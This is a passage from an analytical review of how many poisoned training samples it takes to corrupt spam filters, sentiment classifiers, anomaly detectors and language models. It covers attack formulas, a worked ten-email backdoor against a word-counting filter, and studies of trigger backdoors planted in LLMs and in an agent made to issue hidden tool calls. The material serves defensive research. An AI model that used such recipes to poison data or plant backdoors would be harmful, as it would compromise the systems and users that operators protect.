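Applying this to text is harder. For the digits, the features were the pixels. A filter that records which words are present is nearly as easy to attack, because any list of words can go into an email. But if a neural network computes the features, the attacker has to find a text that produces the desired features. Biggio and colleagues left that problem open. They also assumed that the attacker chooses the label, which they noted may not hold for a spam filter whose users label the mail.

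### What regularisation does to the pull

Most classifiers are trained with regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps the model from fitting the quirks of the training data. The common L2 penalty adds (λ/2)·‖w‖² to the total loss, where λ sets its strength and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The L1 penalty uses the sum of the weights' absolute values instead and tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

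A rough calculation for logistic regression shows how the L2 penalty weakens a poisoned email. Consider a single word, ignore its interactions with others, and suppose the filter's error on the poisoned email is close to 1. The email then shifts the word's weight by about

1 / (λ + Σ p·(1 − p))

where the sum runs over the clean emails that contain the word. If the filter is 90% confident about each of them, each adds 0.09. A word in 500 clean emails has a sum of 45 and a word in 5 has a sum of 0.45. With λ = 1, one poisoned email shifts the first weight by about 0.02 and the second by about 0.69. With λ = 10, the shifts are about 0.02 and 0.10. Stronger regularisation hardly affects the common word, but it makes the rare word about seven times harder to move.

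The neutral value in SpamBayes has a similar effect, and Nelson shows that SpamBayes scores can be derived as a form of regularised training. If m were 100 instead of 1, the attack in the earlier example would raise the score of the supplier's name to 0.73 instead of 0.95. But the name would have scored 0.48 before the attack, too close to neutral for SpamBayes to use it. A larger m protects rare words from poisoning, but the filter also learns less from those words when the training messages are genuine.

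An operator can choose a new regularisation strength at each retraining round, and attacks designed for a fixed strength don't account for this. Biggio and colleagues kept C, which controls regularisation in an SVM, at 1 throughout their digit experiments. According to *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), attacks that ignore changes in regularisation strength lead to overestimates of what the attacker can do. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, came to the same view for logistic regression with an L2 penalty.

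How much regularization helps depends on how the operator chooses its strength, λ. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) tested several classifiers and found that fixing λ in advance can make them perform worse, while L1 and L2 penalties dampened the attack when λ was tuned on a small set of trusted data. A mail service that retrains on whatever arrives would have to set aside some messages for tuning and check their labels, because an attacker who can poison the tuning data may also be able to influence λ.

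## How many samples does it take in a single round of training?

Nelson and colleagues found that about a hundred injected emails were enough to ruin a SpamBayes filter trained on 10,000. They took their mail from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection in which most of the legitimate mail came from Enron. Its compilers took care that the spam didn't stand out for an artificial reason, such as an odd date format.

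The main experiment used 10,000 unpoisoned emails, half of them spam. Nelson and colleagues added attack emails labeled as spam, trained the filter, and counted how many legitimate emails it misclassified in a separate test set. They repeated this ten times, testing on a different part of the data each time, and the results varied little between runs.

They compared three word lists: an English spelling dictionary with 98,568 words, the 90,000 most frequent words in posts to Usenet (an old network of discussion groups), and an idealised list of every word that could appear in the victim's mail. The Usenet list did considerably more damage than the dictionary, even though it was shorter. The two lists shared about 61,000 words, but the Usenet list also had the slang and misspellings that people use in real emails.

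With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that error rate. They don't specify whether the 36% includes emails marked "unsure", but they consider those almost as harmful as false positives because the user has to go looking for them. The idealised list soon made the filter mark all legitimate mail as spam. None of the lists had much effect on how the filter classified actual spam.

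The token formula from the previous section suggests why 101 emails did so much damage. Alongside 5,000 spam emails, they are enough to neutralise any word on the attacker's list that occurs in 99 of the 5,000 legitimate emails and in no other spam, and they turn rarer words into evidence of spam. Most words in a large vocabulary are rarer than that. Only header tokens, which the attacker couldn't alter, and words that occur in several hundred legitimate emails remain as evidence of ham. Emails with enough of these probably made up much of the 64% that the filter still classified correctly.

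### What 1% of the messages leaves out

The 204 Usenet emails held 6.4 times as many tokens as all the clean mail, and 204 dictionary emails held 7 times as many. Both ratios imply that an average clean email had about 290 tokens, so one Usenet attack email was as long as about 310 clean ones. Even with 101 emails, the attacker supplied roughly three-quarters of the tokens in the training data.

At about seven characters a word, each attack email would contain more than 600 kilobytes of text. Many mail servers would accept an email that long. In a comment section with a limit of 290 words per post, the attacker would have to split the Usenet list across posts, and would need about 31,000 comments to post it 101 times.

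Splitting the list would also weaken the attack on a classifier that works like SpamBayes, because every extra comment adds to the number of spam examples. A word that never occurs in the clean spam would be in 2% of the spam examples after the original attack, but in less than 0.3% after the attack with short comments, even though the attacker had submitted about 300 times as many messages.

### Blocking one chosen email

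To test the focused attack, Nelson and colleagues started with a clean inbox of 5,000 emails, half of them spam, and picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets. They simulated an attacker who correctly guesses each word in the target with a fixed probability and puts those words in the attack emails.

When the attacker guessed half of the words in the target email, 100 attack emails made the filter misclassify 32% of the targets. Those emails made up 2% of the training set, twice the fraction in the dictionary attack. But for a target of average length, each attack email needed only about 145 of the target's words, so the whole attack came to about 15,000 words, compared with 9 million for the 101 emails with the Usenet list.

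The attack worked better with more emails and with better guesses of the target's words. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets, and a well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. These rates are rough because there were only 20 targets. Nelson and colleagues describe the 300 emails as 16% of the original training set of 5,000, but 300 is 6% of 5,000, and 16% would be 800 emails. One of the two numbers must be wrong, so the 100-email result is the safer guide to how many emails the attack needs.

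### Two tests on other filters

Earlier tests at Dalhousie University also found that ordinary words in spam harm legitimate mail. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam in 2004, then used that spam to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

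Precision can also fall because a filter catches less spam, but Graham-Cumming concluded from the data that this filter had become more likely to mark messages as spam, so more legitimate mail was being lost. He doesn't give the number of altered emails, so the test doesn't show how many an attacker would need. The test also mixes poisoning with evasion, because the spam in the test set contained the extra words too.

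Graham-Cumming ran his own test with the opposite aim of getting spam delivered, using only emails that the filter correctly labelled as spam. Each had the header of a real spam email and a body of one random eight-letter word. Each email slightly lowers the scores of the words it leaves out, including all the words that spammers use.

Graham-Cumming's filter updated itself on every message it received, using its own labels, so this wasn't a single round of training like the others. At first it caught 99.8% of the 3,417 real spam emails in the test. After he mixed in 100 one-word emails for each real one, 341,700 in all, it caught just under 97%. By his count, 101 more spam emails were delivered, so the attacker had to send more than 3,000 one-word emails for each. The filter also became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical and pointed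 out that an operator could defeat it by deleting rare words from the filter's records.

The dictionary attack also used correctly labelled spam against a word-counting filter, but it needed only 101 emails. Much of the difference arises because each of those emails directly raised the scores of about 90,000 words, whereas a one-word email has only a tiny, indirect effect on the words that matter.

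### When the attacker knows the training data

The dictionary attacker needed to know only which language the victim used. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) considered an attacker who has the entire clean training set and knows how the operator trains. The target was a linear SVM, the widest-margin classifier described earlier, with a straight boundary. It learned to tell positive from negative film reviews using 25,000 examples from IMDB.

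Their method builds the attack one example at a time. It looks for the permitted combination of words and label on which the current classifier has the largest loss, adds that example, updates the classifier and repeats. With 750 poisoned reviews, or 3% of the clean number, the error rate on new reviews rose from 12% to 23%. The operator in this experiment discarded unusual training examples, and even knew the true average of each class, but the attack still worked. (Such defences come up again later.)

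Image classifiers were much harder to poison. Steinhardt and colleagues tried the same approach on handwritten digits and on pictures of dogs and fish, with the same kind of defence. Test error never went above 4%, even with 30% poison. They think the difference is due to the number of features. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, which gives the attacker a lot of room to build a harmful example that the defence doesn't detect. Poison fractions from image experiments may therefore be a poor guide to text.

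Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found more damaging examples by first choosing a target boundary for the classifier. This boundary has to misclassify many new texts but still fit the clean training data fairly well, since training would otherwise not settle on it. To find candidates, they trained classifiers on the clean data plus mislabelled copies of test-set texts. They then searched for poisoned texts that would lead the operator's classifier to a similar boundary.

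On a spam dataset of 4,137 emails, also based on Enron's archive, 1% poison (about 41 emails) raised the overall error rate from 3% to 13%, and 3% poison (124 emails) raised it to 24%. On the IMDB reviews, 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 29%. The operator discarded the most unusual 5% of each class before training, and these results held for each of five ways of deciding what counted as unusual.

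The SpamBayes result is in the same range when converted to the same measure. If 36% of legitimate mail is misclassified and half of all mail is legitimate, the attack causes errors on about 18% of all mail. So an attacker with a word list did at least as much damage with 1% of the messages as one who knew the whole training set. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because SpamBayes accepted emails of 90,000 words and had no defence against unusual emails.

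### Why a few examples can cause many errors

Adding 124 poisoned emails can make a classifier misclassify an additional fifth of its mail only because training doesn't simply minimise the number of mistakes. If it did, the classifier would accept at most one extra mistake on the clean training data for each poisoned email it got right, so the 124 emails could add at most 3 percentage points to the error rate on those data. Koh and colleagues give this limit in a more general form.

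An SVM instead minimises a loss that grows the further an example lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so one extreme email can outweigh many ordinary ones that are only slightly misclassified. In the Enron experiment, the error rate on new mail rose by 21 points, about seven times the 3-point limit.

The attacker doesn't need many different texts either. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a two-class SVM or logistic regression, any boundary an attacker can reach with a set of poisoned examples can also be reached with copies of just two, one for each label. The total number of examples doesn't go up, but the attacker still needs many copies. The proof assumes that the defence accepts a fixed and suitably shaped range of examples, and it may call for a fractional number of copies. Deleting exact duplicates won't necessarily stop this attack, because the attacker can change a few words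 in each copy.

The choice of text can matter more than the number of copies. In the Enron experiment, Koh and colleagues also tried an improved version of the 2017 method with the same 3% poison. When the operator discarded the examples that the classifier fitted worst, the error rate reached only 10%, compared with about 24% for their new attack. Adding real texts with the wrong labels was much less effective than either. A published poison count therefore applies only to the attack that was tested, and a later attack may need fewer samples.

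### How much the attacker's knowledge is worth

Koh and colleagues gave their attacker the clean training set, the test set and the details of the training procedure. They wanted to study the worst case, and accepted that a real attacker would often know less. For example, someone sending spam to a company can't normally read the mail its filter trains on. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that didn't have to make sense to a person, and the attacker chose their labels as well as their words.

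The attacks mostly kept working when the operator, unknown to the attacker, used a different loss function or went through the data only once. The exception was again the defence that discards badly fitted examples, which became much more effective because the attacker could no longer predict how well the classifier would fit the poisoned emails. The attacker still had the training data in all of these tests, so they don't show how many emails an attacker without that data would need.

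Koh and colleagues also varied the operator's regularisation strength, λ, from 0.009 to 0.9, while the attacker assumed it was 0.09. Surprisingly, stronger regularisation generally raised the error rate when the defence discarded examples far from the average of their class, probably because a stronger penalty makes it harder for the classifier to fit the clean emails alongside the poisoned ones.

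Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found the opposite, but they tuned λ on trusted data, whereas the operator in the Enron experiment used each value in turn. Increasing regularisation without trusted data to check the result could make a classifier easier to poison.

### Newer classifiers

The SpamBayes and SVM results show that small amounts of poison could seriously damage classifiers that learned mostly from lists of words. They still matter for filters of that kind, but they don't apply directly to the many newer classifiers that start from a language model already trained on a huge amount of other text. That earlier training might make a word like "invoice" harder to poison, because the model has already learned something about it. It might also spread the damage further, because the model treats related words in similar ways. We can't tell from the old counts which effect is larger.

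Recent studies of phishing and toxicity detectors don't report how many poisoned samples an attack needs. *Every Character Counts* (2025) tests evasion, changing characters in phishing emails to get them past detectors. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) also tests evasion. In one of its experiments, changing about 22% of the words reduced a logistic regression detector's accuracy from 89% to 2% without any poisoned training data. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) discusses poisoning, with Operation Google from 2016 as its example, but doesn't give the number of poisoned posts.

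*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent result. It found that poisoning about 1% of a 6,000-example training set can badly degrade a continually updated classifier that detects jailbreaks (attempts to get around an AI model's safety rules).

For backdoors, the absolute number of poisoned samples may matter more than their share of the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) cites a finding that 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model however large its training set is. The next section covers this finding in detail.

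The table below compares the experiments. Unless otherwise noted, the poison fraction is the poisoned share of all training examples, clean and poisoned, so adding 124 poisoned emails to 4,137 clean ones gives a fraction of 2.9%.

| System | Clean examples | Poison count | Poison fraction | What the attacker knew | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamBayes, Usenet word list; Nelson and colleagues | 10,000 emails | 101 | 1.0% | The language and its common words | Misclassified 36% of legitimate mail |
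| SpamBayes, focused attack; Nelson and colleagues | 5,000 emails | 100 | 2.0% | About half of the target's words | Misclassified 32% of targets |
| SpamBayes, focused attack; Nelson and colleagues | 5,000 emails | 300 (but see the mismatch above) | 5.7% | About 30% of the target's words | Changed the verdict on 60% of targets |
| Dalhousie spam filter; Graham-Cumming | Not given | Not given | Not given | Common English words | Precision fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84% |
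| Filter that updated on every email; Graham-Cumming | 10,075 emails, after initial training | 341,700 | About 97% of mail received during the test | A header that the filter recognised as spam | Let through 101 of 3,417 spam emails |
| Linear SVM, IMDB reviews; Steinhardt and colleagues | 25,000 reviews | 750 | 2.9% | Training data and procedure | Error rose from 12% to 23% |
| Linear SVM, IMDB reviews; Koh and colleagues | 25,000 reviews | 750 | 2.9% | Training data, test data and procedure | Error rose from 12% to 29% |
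| Linear SVM, Enron emails; Koh and colleagues | 4,137 emails | About 41 | 1.0% | Training data, test data and procedure | Error rose from 3% to 13% |
| Linear SVM, Enron emails; Koh and colleagues | 4,137 emails | About 124 | 2.9% | Training data, test data and procedure | Error rose from 3% to 24% |
| Jailbreak classifier, 2026; Huang and colleagues | About 5,940 prompts | About 60 | About 1% | In general terms, how the operator updates it | Severe loss of accuracy |

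## Does a larger training set protect the classifier?

A larger training set helps protect a classifier against attacks meant to cause errors on ordinary texts, but it does almost nothing against backdoors whose trigger never occurs in the clean data. Clean data contain many examples that counteract the first kind of attack, so its success depends on the fraction of the training set that is poisoned. If the operator collects ten times as much clean data, the attacker must send ten times as many poisoned texts. More clean data don't counteract the backdoor, because none of the added texts contain its trigger. In experiments on language models, the number of poisoned texts needed for a backdoor hardly changed as the training set grew.

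### The limit that Kearns and Li proved

The classic argument that the fraction of poisoned examples matters comes from Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. In their model, each training example has a fixed probability, η, of coming from an adversary, who can give it any features and any label. The adversary has unlimited computing power and can see everything the learner has done so far.

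Under these conditions, no learner can guarantee an error rate of ε if the fraction of examples the adversary supplies, η, is ε/(1 + ε) or more. According to *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, this holds for every nontrivial task, however many examples the learner gets. The adversary can therefore force, in the worst case, an error rate of η/(1 − η), which is 1.01% when 1% of the examples are poisoned.

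Suppose invoices make up about 1% of an organisation's mail, and the filter can learn whether they are legitimate only from their labels. An attacker who supplies 1% of the training emails sends copies of the invoices and gets them labelled as spam. An archive of 10,000 emails then holds about 100 invoices labelled legitimate and 100 identical ones labelled spam. The data would be the same if invoices really were spam and the attacker had got the copies labelled as legitimate. The filter therefore has no way to determine which label is correct, and if it applies the wrong one, it misclassifies every invoice, or about 1% of the mail.

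With a million emails in the archive, the filter trains on 10,000 invoices with each label and classifies invoices no more accurately than it did with the smaller archive. The attacker, however, has had to send 10,000 emails instead of 100. A larger archive therefore helps against an attacker who can send only a limited number of emails, but not against one who maintains the same share of the traffic.

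Honest mistakes are easier to deal with because more data can overcome them if each label independently has the same chance, below one half, of being wrong. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can be modified to reach any accuracy in that case. An operator can cope with users who click the wrong button at random by collecting more clicks.

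More data also help a learner get close to Kearns and Li's limit. *Sample efficient strategies* shows that if η is below ε/(1 + ε) by a margin Δ, the learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d measures how many different labellings the classifier can represent. Shrinking the margin to a tenth multiplies the first term by 100 and the second by 10.

Real classifiers can do much worse than the limit, which is the error rate of the best possible learner, one that operators don't have. In the SpamBayes experiment, 1% poison led to errors on about 18% of all mail. But Kearns and Li's adversary can choose both the text and the label, which few real attackers can do.

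### When the attacker cares about one text

An attacker who wants to change the verdict on a single text can do more damage with the same fraction of the training set. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) analyses an attacker who knows which text the classifier will label and can replace some training examples. If the number of replacements grows more slowly than the training set, say from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million, learning remains possible, and a suitable learner can certify how many replacements would leave a prediction unchanged. If the number grows in proportion to the training set, the attacker can drive the expected error towards 100% on some tasks.

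In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a limit on how large a fraction of the training set can be tampered with before every learner fails. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can label a given text correctly with a set probability. They conjectured that an attacker who inserts or removes on the order of N/n examples in a training set of N can reduce any learner to guessing about that text.

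If learning requires n examples and N/n of the N training examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average, so such a sample can't be relied on to be clean.

For example, if a filter needs 500 emails to learn to recognise a certain kind of invoice, the lethal dose is on the order of 20 emails in an archive of 10,000 and 2,000 in an archive of a million. For a kind of email that takes only 50 examples to learn, the lethal dose is ten times as large. These figures are approximate because the estimate holds only up to a constant factor.

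An operator can get within a constant factor of this dose by splitting the archive into groups of n emails, training a classifier on each group and taking a majority vote. An inserted email can mislead only the classifier trained on its group. If there are 2,000 classifiers and all would have voted correctly, the attacker has to mislead about 1,000 of them to change the result.

The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can delete examples as well as add them, but someone who sends emails to a filter can't normally delete anything. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for a few idealised tasks, including one that requires pure memorisation and one in which each class forms a round cloud of points, but it remains unproven for real text.

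It also concerns the best learner and the best defence. An ordinary classifier may fail with far less poisoned data, and the results on backdoors suggest that classifiers trained in the ordinary way do.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave larger models more text, as developers normally do, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through it. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it.

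The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

Model size and data size rose together in this comparison, so the larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples might have hidden some dilution of the poison. To check, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. The attack worked about equally well with both amounts, though they differ only by a factor of four.

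In a second experiment, the researchers continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The fraction of poisoned samples ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success rate was similar across runs after the same number of poisoned samples, however much clean text came between them.

The number of poisoned samples needed did depend on how they were spread across batches, the groups of examples used for each training update. The attack needed more samples when they were packed densely into batches. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive update steps on poisoned data for the attack to work, but they leave this for others to test.

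The logistic regression formula from earlier makes the idea plausible. The model evaluates all the examples in a batch with the same weights, so many copies of one poisoned text push those weights in the same direction at once. Copies in later batches act on the error that remains after the previous update. When Pythia was trained on batches containing only poisoned samples, the attack took about four batches, or some 4,100 samples.

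### Fine-tuning on a smaller dataset

Operators often build a classifier by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues also tested backdoors in fine-tuning, though again on models that write text. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

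The added clean examples were harmless questions with ordinary answers. The examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests when the trigger was absent were always equal in number to the poisoned ones. The test therefore shows that unrelated data don't dilute a backdoor, but not what many closely related clean examples would do.

With GPT-3.5-turbo and the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned samples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The poisoned fraction of the data fell from between 5% and 9% to less than 0.1%. The learning rate mattered more than dataset size. On 1,000 examples, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned samples needed from 90 to 20.

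Souly and colleagues also fitted formulas to their results. In the fine-tuning formulas, the number of samples an attacker needs grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. Under the formula for Llama, the attacker would need only three or four more samples if the dataset were a hundred times larger. They warn that many other formulas would fit the same range, so extrapolating far beyond 100,000 examples would be unwise.

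The number of poisoned examples needed can be large even when it stays nearly constant. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue a hidden tool call, using 161 fine-tuning runs on the model Qwen3-4B. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. With about 1,000 or more, it commonly did. As with Llama, a larger clean set gave no protection, but the largest clean set was only four times the size of the smallest.

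The fraction of poisoned examples still mattered for keeping the backdoor hidden. If they outnumbered the clean ones, the agent began to misbehave without the trigger. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed therefore has a maximum number of examples to inject as well as a minimum, and a small training set narrows the gap between them.

### A backdoor in a text classifier

The closest evidence on a text classifier comes from an older paper, *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020). Wallace, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They wanted it to label any sentence containing a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond: No Time to Die", as positive.

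They added 50 negative sentences that contained the phrase and were labelled "positive". For each of the three phrases they tried, the classifier then mislabelled all 100 negative test sentences containing it. Its accuracy on other sentences fell by at most 0.1 points, from 94.8% to 94.7%.

They also made poisoned texts that didn't contain the phrase, so an operator couldn't find them by searching the training data for it. A search procedure started with sentences containing the phrase and replaced one token at a time, guided by an estimate of how training on the result would change the classifier. With 50 of these texts, the attack succeeded on 49% of the test sentences for the phrase "James Bond".

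The 50 examples made up 0.07% of a training set of 67,439. Most of that set consists of fragments cut from about 6,900 complete sentences. Counting only the complete sentences as clean data raises the fraction tenfold, to 0.7%.

Wallace and colleagues didn't vary the size of the training set, so their result doesn't show whether success depends on the number of injected examples or on their share of the data. Their attack on a translation model, trained on 160,239 sentence pairs, worked every time with more than 30 injected examples. That is fewer than the 50 used against the classifier, and the dataset is much larger, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

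In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues attacked T5, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions. According to Souly and colleagues, as few as 100 poisoned examples gave words of the attacker's choice a negative meaning, but Wan and colleagues didn't vary the mix of clean and poisoned data.

### Why learned features make backdoors cheaper

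*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial explanation. It models each class as a cloud of points. The attacker shifts a fraction π of the points in one class by a distance α, which represents the strength of the trigger, and relabels those points.

Poisoned training samples change a linear classifier's weight in the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to πα. At test time the trigger shifts a new input by α, so its effect is proportional to πα². A network that learns its own features can build a detector for the trigger. The detector's strength grows with πα² and its response grows with the square of the shift, so the effect is proportional to πα⁴. If the attacker's fraction π falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong to have the same effect on a linear classifier, but only about three times as strong for the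 feature-learning network.

This result doesn't fully account for the near-constant count, although Seddik and Seddik present it as the theoretical counterpart. If the trigger strength α is fixed, πα⁴ stays the same only if the poisoned fraction π does, so the poison count would still have to grow in proportion to the training set. From Souly and colleagues' smallest model to their largest, the poisoned fraction fell about 22-fold. Under this theory, that would require a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, but Souly and colleagues used the same kind of trigger throughout.

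The theory also assumes that the clean data vary in every direction, including the direction of the trigger. That is reasonable for the images and synthetic data used in the experiments, but it may not hold for text, because a made-up trigger word may not occur in the clean texts at all.

### What a larger archive does to a word's score

The SpamBayes formula shows what difference this makes. For a word that occurs in no clean email, the only evidence is the k poisoned emails that contain it. If these carry the spam label, the raw score is 1, and the smoothed score is

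f(w) = (m·x + k) / (m + k)

where x is the neutral value and m its weight, as before. The size of the clean archive doesn't appear. With x = 0.5 and m = 1, one poisoned email raises the score to 0.75 and four raise it to 0.9, whether the archive holds a thousand emails or a billion.

For a word that already appears in the clean data, the archive's size can matter a great deal. The table shows how many poisoned emails it takes before SpamBayes counts a word as evidence of spam, which requires a score above 0.6. Half of each archive is spam.

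| Word in the clean data | Archive of 10,000 | Archive of 100,000 | Archive of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In 5 legitimate emails at every size | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| In 0.1% of legitimate emails | 8 | 76 | 752 |
| In 10% of legitimate emails and 1% of spam | 824 | About 8,200 | About 82,000 |

For the common word, the attacker needs about 7.6% of the training set at every size, so the number of injected samples needed grows in proportion to the set. The second row shows that a larger archive doesn't automatically protect a rare word. If the supplier sent five emails and never wrote again, a million emails from other people add no evidence about the supplier's name.

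An attacker could use the same arithmetic to build a backdoor into the filter with ten emails, whatever the size of the archive. Suppose the ten emails are harmless, are correctly labelled as legitimate, and each contain the same 25 made-up words. Each of these words then scores about 0.05. A spam email with ten informative words that score 0.95 would normally go to the spam folder. With the 25 made-up words added, its overall score falls to about 0.13, and it reaches the inbox.

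This illustration doesn't prove anything about neural networks, which don't keep a separate count for each word. Logistic regression is more similar to them, and a clean email still doesn't change the weight of a word it doesn't contain, because that feature is zero. But in a neural classifier, the trigger shares parameters with ordinary words, so training on clean data can indirectly strengthen or weaken a backdoor.

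Regularisation can also make the archive's size matter. Some operators set the penalty on large weights relative to the average loss per example. As the training set grows, each text's loss then counts for less against the penalty, so a fixed number of poisoned texts has less effect, even on a new word.

An operator who enlarges the training set should also consider where the extra texts come from, because an attacker may have written some of them. If an attacker writes 0.1% of the comments on a site, 10,000 comments include 10 of the attacker's and a million include 1,000. The fraction is the same, so it is no easier for the attacker to raise the overall error rate. Planting a backdoor does become easier, because 10 examples are fewer than any of these experiments needed, while 1,000 is twenty times as many as Wallace and colleagues used on their sentiment classifier.

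## How does the number change when the classifier is retrained again and again?

Each retraining gives an attacker another chance to move the classifier from where the last one left it. The number of samples the attacker needs depends mainly on whether the operator keeps old data and on how much of the new data comes from other people. The most exact results concern anomaly detectors, which learn what normal input looks like and flag anything too different from it. A detector's own output determines which inputs it is trained on, so these results apply only partly to text classifiers.

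### A detector that trains on what it accepts

The simplest such detector, the online centroid detector, treats each input as a point in feature space and tracks the centre, which is the average of its training points. It accepts a new point as normal if the point lies within a fixed distance r of the centre. The detector then adds each accepted point to its training data, which moves the centre slightly.

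In *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (2019), Joseph, Nelson and colleagues trace the first analysis of attacks on this detector to Nelson in 2005 and to Nelson and Joseph in 2006. The analysis grew out of an email virus detector that Nelson and his colleagues had built. The virus detector learned what a user's normal outgoing mail looks like from features such as the number of attachments and the average number of words. Nelson and his colleagues hadn't considered that someone might contaminate its training data.

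Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious input that lies outside the ball. The detector doesn't train on inputs it flags, so the attacker has to move the ball towards this target by sending points that the detector already accepts. The best place for each point is on the edge of the ball, on the line from the centre to the target. When the centre moves, the edge moves too, so the next point can be a little closer to the target.

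The relative displacement, D, is the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii. A target one radius beyond the edge of the ball requires a displacement of 1. The theorems apply to an attacker who knows the current centre and can add points but not change or delete any.

### If the operator keeps all the data

Say the detector starts with n clean points, and from then on only the attacker sends anything. The first attack point is one of n + 1 points and lies a distance r from the centre, so it moves the centre by r/(n + 1). The second moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points, the displacement in radii is

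D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The logarithm comes from comparing the sum with the area under the curve 1/x. Each term 1/(n + k) is smaller than the area between n + k − 1 and n + k, and these areas add up to ln(n + i) − ln(n). Nelson and Joseph were the first to show that the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the displacement. The proof given here follows Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Solving for i gives the number of attack points:

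i ≥ n·(e^D − 1)

If the detector starts with 10,000 clean points, an attacker needs at least about 17,200 points to move its centre by one radius, 63,900 to move it by two and 190,900 to move it by three. Each additional radius requires about 2.7 times as many points as the one before, because the centre becomes harder to move as the archive grows.

This assumes that the detector updates after every point. Many operators retrain in rounds, and all the points sent between two rounds must then fit inside the same ball. If one round multiplies the amount of data by q, the new points make up a share 1 − 1/q of the total, and they move the centre by that share of a radius. Nelson showed that the attacker does best by multiplying the data by the same factor in every round. Over T rounds this requires at least

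n·[(1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1]

attack points. For a detector that starts with 10,000 clean points, the formula gives:

| Retraining rounds | One radius | Two radii | Three radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 2 | 30,000 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 5 | 20,500 | 118,600 | 966,600 |
| 10 | 18,700 | 83,100 | 344,000 |
| 52 | 17,400 | 66,900 | 209,800 |
| After every point | 17,200 | 63,900 | 190,900 |

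When a classifier is retrained infrequently, an attacker needs many more points to reach a distant target, or cannot reach it at all. But an operator who retrains weekly for a year gets almost none of this protection. The attacker also has to send more points before each round than before the previous one. Moving the centre one radius in ten rounds takes about 1,100 points before the first round and 2,900 before the last.

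### If old data drop out

An archive that is hard for an attacker to move is also slow to follow genuine changes. Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a detector that holds a fixed number of points, n, and removes one whenever it adds one. If it removes a point at random, the removed point lies at the current centre on average. Each attack point then moves the centre by r/n, however many came before, and the expected displacement is

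D = i/n

With a window of 10,000 points, the attacker needs 10,000 points for one radius, 20,000 for two and 30,000 for three.

Kloft and Laskov consider a sliding window, which removes the oldest point, about equally insecure. Working through the same attack suggests it is somewhat less secure. The first points removed are clean ones around the original centre, so losing them moves the current centre further in the attacker's direction. The attacker then needs about 6,900 points to move the centre one radius, and in the long run moves it about two radii per window.

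| Displacement | All data kept | Window of 10,000, random point removed | Window of 10,000, oldest point removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radius | 17,200 | 10,000 | 6,900 |
| Two radii | 63,900 | 20,000 | 11,600 |
| Three radii | 190,900 | 30,000 | 16,700 |

The last column also assumes an update after every point. If the operator retrains only after new data have replaced the whole window, the number of points needed rises back to 10,000 per radius.

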